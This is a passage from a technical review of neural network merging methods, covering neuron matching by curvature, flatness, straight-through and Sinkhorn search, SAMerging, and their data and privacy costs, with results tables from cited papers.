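½(w_A − w_B)ᵀ(H_A⁻¹ + H_B⁻¹)⁻¹(w_A − w_B)

The merged neuron gets the weights (H_A + H_B)⁻¹(H_A w_A + H_B w_B), which is the Fisher-weighted average formula applied to one neuron at a time. If either network is insensitive to a weight, merging raises the loss only slightly, because the merged weight can stay close to its value in the other network.

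The curvature here isn't that of the network's loss. He and colleagues measure the error in a layer's output before the activation function, so H depends only on the signals entering the layer. If x is the vector of those signals, H is proportional to the average of xxᵀ. When both networks have the same H and equal importance, the cost is proportional to the average of

((w_A − w_B)·x)²

When the curvature-weighted distance between two neurons equals the squared difference between their responses to the data, using it is a form of activation matching. Any success it has could then come from comparing those responses.

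The method worked well on small networks. He and colleagues trained two digit classifiers, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, from different random starts. The classifiers had test errors of 1.57% and 1.60%. Merging every neuron in the first hidden layer raised the average error by 0.95 percentage points without any retraining, while merging random pairs of neurons gave an error of 33.47%. Merging both hidden layers raised the error by 1.50 points, and 550 steps of retraining brought the error down to 1.64%.

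They also merged all the hidden layers of two VGG-16 networks, one trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photos and the other to recognise attributes of faces. The errors rose by 3.76 and 2.59 points, but this was with retraining after each layer was merged. Merging one layer raised the ImageNet error to 36.07%, and 1,000 steps of retraining then lowered it to 13.35%.

These results don't isolate the effect of curvature. The baseline was random pairing, which almost any sensible cost would beat, and it also copied one neuron's weights from each pair instead of combining the two. Each task also kept its own output layer, so the result was not a plain average of two whole networks.

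### Matching the spread of each weight

The closest relative since Flat Weight Matching comes from Bayesian neural networks. In these, training gives each weight a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, instead of a single value. The standard deviation is related to flatness. If the loss summed over the training data has curvature h along a weight, and the weight's prior distribution has variance α², the best-fitting Gaussian has variance

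s² = 1/(h + 1/α²)

so a weight in a flat direction gets a wide distribution.

Rossi, Singh and Hannagan (2023), in *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, match two such networks by minimising

‖m_A − Πm_B‖² + ‖s_A − Πs_B‖²

where m and s are the vectors of means and standard deviations. The extra term favours pairing weights that are about equally flat. It does not favour a flat path between the networks, and two equally sharp weights match as well as two equally flat ones.

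With this cost, Rossi and colleagues removed the barrier between perceptrons on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and almost removed it between ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. A barrier remained on CIFAR-100. They didn't try the same networks without the flatness term, so its contribution is unknown. They compared their results with ordinary ResNet-20s after plain weight matching. The barriers were similar for narrow networks and slightly lower for the ordinary networks at larger widths. This comparison shows no benefit from the flatness term, although the two kinds of network differ in other ways.

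The flatness term may have differed little from one order to another. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) trained ResNet-20s with Rossi and colleagues' settings and found that, at 16 and 32 times the usual width, the standard deviations varied little within each hidden layer. If they were all equal, the flatness term would be the same for every order.

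Rossi and colleagues considered another cost that is closer to the one the barrier estimate implies. This was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It divides each squared difference in means by a variance, which by the formula for s² is the same as multiplying it by h + 1/α². The result is a curvature-weighted distance plus a multiple of the ordinary one. They rejected this cost because they thought it reduced to the plain distance between the means, but that is true only if all the variances are equal. For example, if both networks have variances of 1 and 4, the divergence includes a sum of variance ratios that is 2 when equal variances are paired and 4.25 when they are swapped. They therefore had a cost with real curvature weights available but did not test it.

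### Flatness around the average

A matching cost could also reward flatness at the merged network itself, but Ryum and Kang's main result is a reason to be careful with this. They averaged pairs of separately trained Bayesian ResNet-20s without reordering any neurons. They evaluated each average once with the mean weights alone, and once by adding random noise to the weights, according to the averaged standard deviations, and averaging the predictions of 128 noisy copies.

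The barrier for the mean weights, measured after the same temperature calibration that *Do We Really Need Permutations?* uses, fell as the networks got wider, but the barrier for the noisy copies stayed high. At 32 times the usual width, the average performed well without noise, but noise of this size removed most of its accuracy while hardly affecting the parents.

If the two parents run side by side inside the average without interfering, averaging the weights halves each parent's contribution to the output. The output's squared size is then a quarter of what it would otherwise be for an input of the same size. The noise is as strong as before, so its squared size relative to the output's is four times as large. Ryum and Kang measured median ratios of 3.94 and 3.81 at the two largest widths, compared with 2.75 at normal width. Halving the standard deviations at the midpoint largely closed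 the accuracy gap for the widest networks.

Scale explains part of this. If the parents' weight vectors are equally long and at right angles, the average's squared length is half of theirs, so noise in proportion to the weights would also be weaker. The noise's squared size relative to the output would then be twice that in the parents instead of four times. Even so, a cost that simply rewarded tolerance to noise at the merged network could favour a flatter average over one with a lower loss.

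## Is it better to lower the merged model's loss directly?

Distance and flatness are proxies for the loss of the averaged network, which is what matters in a merge. Given some data, a matching method can measure that loss for any neuron order it tries. Methods that do this far outperform weight matching when the two networks were trained on different datasets.

### Searching for the order with the lowest merged loss

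There are far too many neuron orders to try them all. Ainsworth and colleagues report that Entezari and colleagues searched by simulated annealing, a form of guided trial and error, which took days and lowered the barrier only modestly. Gradient descent is usually faster, but it works by making small changes, and a neuron order can't change by a small amount.

Straight-through estimator matching gets around this with a spare set of weights, w, which can take any value and serves only to select an order for B. The goal is to

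minimise L(½[a + proj(w)]) over w

where proj(w) is the reordered copy of B that lies closest to w. The search has five steps:

1. Set w equal to A's weights.
2. Use the weight-matching algorithm to find the order that brings B closest to w.
3. Average A with this reordered B and compute the average's loss on a batch of training examples.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the reordered B, and apply it to w instead.
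5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new batches.

A tiny change in w almost never changes the order, so the true gradient with respect to w is zero and gives no direction for updating w. Step 4 instead passes the gradient straight through the projection, as if w and the reordered B were the same, which is where the method gets its name.

Suppose B's two neurons have weights of 3 and 1, and w starts at (1.2, 1.0), so the closest order is (3, 1). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.5) and the learning rate is 0.1, each step moves w by (−0.05, 0.05). After two steps w is (1.1, 1.1), and both orders are equally close. The third step makes the second entry larger, so the order flips to (1, 3). The first step alone is too small to change the order, but the steps add up in w.

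Because w starts at A, the first order is the one that weight matching gives. Ainsworth and colleagues found that starting at A worked better than starting at a random point, even after long searches, and they don't know why the advantage lasts.

The point at which the gradient is taken also matters. Flat Weight Matching uses the gradient at B, far from the average. Ainsworth and colleagues tried the gradient at A, choosing the order that put B in the direction of steepest descent. They found such directions, but the loss dipped only at first and then rose to a high barrier. Straight-through matching takes its gradient at the average.

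### A smooth alternative

In *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, Guerrero Peña, Medeiros and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing order with a soft one that can change gradually. Each layer has a matrix X of adjustable scores. They take the exponential of every entry of X/τ, then alternate between dividing each row by its sum and dividing each column by its sum. After enough rounds (they use 20), every row and column adds up to about 1, as in a permutation matrix, but the entries can be fractions.

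For a layer with two neurons, if X has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the matching weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and almost exactly 1 and 0 at τ = 0.1. These weights change smoothly with X, so gradient descent can adjust all the layers together to minimise any differentiable cost. As with optimal transport fusion, though, mixing neurons can change B's function.

Guerrero Peña and colleagues tested three objective functions on networks with two hidden layers, repeating each experiment 50 times. The last column of the table covers networks trained to fit cubic curves.

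| Method | What it minimises | Barrier, MNIST | Barrier, CIFAR-10 | Barrier, cubic curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | nothing | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.58 |
| Weight matching | distance | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Sinkhorn | distance | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Straight-through | loss at the midpoint | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn | loss at the midpoint | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Sinkhorn | loss at random points on the line | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

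The table shows the effects of the objective and the search method separately. On CIFAR-10, switching the Sinkhorn method's objective from distance to midpoint loss cut the barrier from 0.19 to 0.05. With midpoint loss as the objective, replacing the straight-through search with the Sinkhorn search cut it from 0.15 to 0.05. So some of the barrier that remains after straight-through matching comes from an imperfect search.

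For the cubic curves, minimising distance gave a slightly lower barrier than minimising the midpoint loss, but the results varied a lot between runs. Guerrero Peña and colleagues warn that minimising the loss only at the midpoint can leave a higher loss elsewhere on the line, so they also tried random points.

### Networks that learned from different data

For networks trained on the same dataset, Ainsworth and colleagues found only a small gap between weight matching and the straight-through method. Yamada and colleagues found a much larger gap when the datasets differed. They used fully connected networks for the handwritten digits (including USPS) and clothing images, and ResNet-20s of 16 times the usual width for CIFAR-10, with the REPAIR correction. For split CIFAR-10, one network learned five classes and the other learned the remaining five.

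The table shows accuracy on an equal mixture of both datasets. The small samples contain 10 images per class, or 50 for CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST and MNIST turned 90° | USPS and MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the two parents | 57.61% | 76.04% | 48.90% | 53.21% |
| Plain average | 56.14% | 68.85% | 10.00% | 45.75% |
| Weight matching | 70.92% | 84.21% | 58.91% | 55.61% |
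| Straight-through, all the data | 93.52% | 95.50% | 89.80% | 83.76% |
| Straight-through, small random sample | 88.78% | 93.30% | 82.60% | 77.77% |
| Straight-through, small synthetic set | 88.78% | 92.50% | 71.95% | 80.94% |
| New network trained on the random sample | 67.77% | 76.69% | 38.50% | 66.03% |
| Ensemble of the parents | 84.51% | 93.46% | 79.79% | 75.93% |
| One network trained on both datasets | 98.19% | 96.92% | 95.63% | 94.03% |

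Straight-through matching with all the data beat weight matching by 11 to 31 percentage points. It also beat the ensemble in every case, using half the computation per prediction. That comparison somewhat favours the merge, because the search used both datasets to choose the order, while the ensemble only averaged two sets of predictions. Joint training was still better, by 1.4 points for the two digit sets and by 10.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

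Access to data alone doesn't explain the gain. Yamada and colleagues also tested ZipIt!, which uses the full datasets to find neurons with correlated outputs and can combine neurons within one network as well as between two. It reached 71.35% on the rotated digits, about the same as weight matching, and 58.95% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. When they split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes, ZipIt! reached 27.9% and the straight-through method 62.94%. These results suggest that the gain comes from using the data to measure the merged model's loss, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

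### How few images are enough?

Cutting the data to ten images per class, about 0.2% of the training set for MNIST, lowered straight-through matching's score by only 2 to 6 points on the three pairs where this was done. On split CIFAR-10, cutting it to 50 images per class, or 1% of the data, lowered the score by 7 points. Yamada and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the images, and none was better than picking them at random.

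They also tried dataset condensation, which creates artificial images that produce similar gradients to the real ones during training. These images did better than the random sample on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but much worse on split CIFAR-10, where the artificial images came from a different, publicly available method.

A new network trained on the same small sample did far worse than the merge. The merge starts from two networks that have already learned from full datasets, and reordering can't damage what either has learned. The search only has to choose an order, so a rough estimate of the loss may be enough.

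Another way to use a small dataset is to fine-tune the average after weight matching. With the synthetic images, this gave 81.26% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, slightly more than straight-through matching. But it gave only 69.60% on the rotated digits, below the 70.92% of weight matching alone, and 52.60% on split CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning can change any weight to fit a few hundred images, including weights that were right for the rest of the data.

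### Does a flatter path cause the success or result from it?

Yamada and colleagues plotted the loss on the line between the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks and found that it rose less after straight-through matching than after weight matching. They attribute this to straight-through matching's goal of lowering the barrier directly, "which leads to flatter loss landscapes". On this view, the flatter path results from finding a good order for the neurons.

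The accuracies support them. Averaging the same MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks gave accuracies of 45.75%, 55.61% or 83.76%, depending on how the networks' units were ordered, and reordering units doesn't change how flat the original networks' minima are.

Closer weights are also an unlikely explanation. Straight-through matching brought the networks' weights closer together than they were in their original order, but weight matching, which is designed to minimize that distance, did much worse.

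### Three or more networks

Finding a good neuron order for each pair of networks doesn't guarantee a good average of three. Yamada and colleagues used straight-through matching to align two networks, one trained on rotated digits and the other on Fashion-MNIST, with a third trained on MNIST. They tested the results on a mixture of all three datasets.

| Merged networks | Accuracy on all three datasets |
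|---|---|
| MNIST and rotated MNIST | 65.66% |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 60.00% |
| All three, equal weights | 53.18% |
| MNIST and rotated MNIST first, then Fashion-MNIST | 47.72% |
| Rotated MNIST and Fashion-MNIST first, then MNIST | 53.19% |
| All three, best weights | 65.66% |

Adding the third network made the average worse. Even with the best mixing weights, the average only matched the score for MNIST and rotated MNIST, presumably because the Fashion-MNIST network's weight was zero. The paper also lists 53.18% for the MNIST network alone, but this is probably an error, since that network's scores on the pairs of datasets imply about 40%.

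The likely cause is that the search never considered the rotated and Fashion-MNIST networks together. If a, b and c are the three weight vectors, their average is

(a + b + c)/3 = ⅓a + ⅔ × (b + c)/2

so it lies twice as close to the midpoint of b and c as it does to a. Matching each of them to a says nothing about the loss at that midpoint. In the group's plots, accuracy was high only near the two lines along which they had explicitly lowered the barrier.

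It is easier to merge many networks when they were trained on the same data. Ainsworth and colleagues extended weight matching to five MNIST networks, and the merged network had a test loss of 0.073, compared with a mean of 0.129 for the originals. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 98.31% compared with at least 98.54% for each original, but its wrong predictions were less overconfident.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) found that search methods designed for two networks can fail to bring several into one low-loss basin. They developed STE-MM, a straight-through method for many networks, which kept the merged network's test loss close to those of the originals. The barriers between all pairs of reordered networks were also small, which was not the case in the three-dataset experiment.

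They also measured the Hessian trace around the merged network, which fell as they added more networks. They take this as a sign that linear mode connectivity is more likely to hold for many networks. This is one of the few results that link flatness to a successful merge of separately trained networks, but it concerns flatness after the merge, at a point the search had already selected for low loss.

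Averaging more networks tends to produce smaller weights, which could also affect the trace. In a network whose outputs don't depend on the scale of its weights, halving the weights multiplies the trace by four. In a deep network without normalisation layers, smaller weights tend to shrink the outputs, and often the curvature too. A scale-corrected measure would show how much of the fall in the trace reflects a wider basin.

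A low trace doesn't rule out a barrier either, so the small pairwise barriers are more direct evidence of a shared basin.

### Seeking flatness at the merged model

SAMerging, a method from December 2025, optimizes for both low loss and flatness when merging models. In *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, Dalili and Mahdavi apply it to models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It doesn't match neurons, so it doesn't solve the problem of merging networks trained from different random initializations.

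SAMerging gives each task's update a coefficient, λ, as task arithmetic does, but the coefficient can differ from layer to layer. It learns only these coefficients. It runs unlabelled examples from each task through the merged model and that task's fine-tuned model, and minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted probabilities. Training one model to imitate others in this way is called distillation.

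The method uses SAM to search for the coefficients λ, minimising the worst divergence within a small distance of their current values. It therefore looks for flatness only in the directions that change the mix of updates. With eight tasks and twelve layers, there are 96 such directions, out of many millions in the full weight space.

A PAC-Bayes bound motivates this choice. It limits the merged model's loss on new data by a sum of terms, including each fine-tuned model's training loss and flatness on its own task. With equal task weights, the flatness of the merged model appears in the term

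2 × √G × D

Here G is the mean squared length of the gradient for a single example at the merged model, and D is the root-mean-square distance from the fine-tuned models to the merged one. If the gradients were half as long, the fine-tuned models could be twice as far from the merged one without changing this term. Another term grows with D² and doesn't depend on flatness at the merged model.

The bound can't explain why barriers disappear, because its assumptions already exclude them. It assumes that the network's outputs are linear in the weights near the pretrained model and that the loss is convex in the outputs. The loss is then convex in the weights, so along the line between two models it can't rise above the linear interpolation of their losses. The linear approximation may be reasonable for models that have moved only a little in fine-tuning, but not for separately trained ones.

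A second bound supports the distillation objective. It limits the merged model's error rate to √(2K) plus a fixed term for the fine-tuned models' own errors, where K is the mean divergence. Even a divergence of 0.02 allows an error of 20%, so the bound supports reducing K during training but is too loose to predict accuracy usefully.

SAMerging performs well in practice. The table gives mean accuracy for two CLIP models after merging across eight or twenty image tasks, using 1,600 unlabelled images per task.

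| Model | Tasks | Plain average | SAMerging | Joint training | Separate fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 66.3% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 90.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | 20 | 61.1% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 79.9% | 92.6% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 20 | 71.1% | 89.9% | 91.8% | 93.5% |

With just 16 images per task, it still reached 83.8% for ViT-B/32 on eight tasks. On seven language tasks with GPT-2, it scored 74.9, compared with 56.1 for the plain average and 82.0 for the separate models.

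Very little of the gain comes from flatness. Dalili and Mahdavi tested their method with parts removed, using ViT-B/32 on eight tasks. The full method scored 85.2% in this test, lower than in their main results. It scored 84.2% without SAM, 84.7% without the distillation objective, and 83.5% without either, so SAM added 1.0 to 1.2 points. The version with neither was already about 17 points above the plain average, so learning the coefficients from data accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

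Plots along two of the updates showed a wider low-loss region for SAMerging than for AdaMerging, an earlier method that learns coefficients by making the merged model's predictions more confident. AdaMerging uses a different objective and doesn't use SAM, so the plots don't show which of these differences widened the region.

### Data, computation and privacy

Weight matching needs no data and little time. On one GPU, Ainsworth and colleagues matched small perceptrons in 3 seconds, ResNet-50s in 33 seconds and ResNet-20s at 32 times the usual width in 194 seconds. Straight-through matching repeats the matching at every step and also computes a gradient. At 194 seconds each, 1,000 matchings would take 54 hours, although a search that starts from the previous step's order may finish sooner. The Sinkhorn method avoids the repeated matching but generally uses more memory.

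Yamada and colleagues compared merging with joint training on split CIFAR-10. With a small sample, merging by straight-through matching reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than joint training, up to the accuracy where merging stops improving. Merging therefore makes sense for someone who already has both networks, but anyone who has to train them first, and can pool the data, would get a better network from joint training.

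For very wide networks, plain averaging with temperature calibration, as in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, may make the permutation search unnecessary, but such wide networks take more compute to train and run.

SAMerging needs no labels, which makes data easier to collect. However, it has to run every fine-tuned model as a teacher during the merge, and SAM doubles the number of gradient computations.

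Privacy can rule out the more accurate methods. Ainsworth and colleagues give the example of an organisation that can't combine its datasets because of data protection law, or because the data must stay on users' devices. Weight matching works in these cases because only the weights have to be shared. Even a random sample of ten images per class consists of real training examples, which could be medical scans or private photographs. Synthetic images avoid sharing the originals but may still reveal something about them, and Yamada and colleagues leave open whether such images protect privacy.

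The owners could also keep their data and share gradients. The loss on the mixture is the mean of the losses on the two datasets, so its gradient is the mean of the gradients that the owners compute on their own data. Straight-through matching could then run without pooling any images, but the owners would have to exchange gradients at every step. Gradients can leak information about the data, so this would reduce the privacy problem without removing it.
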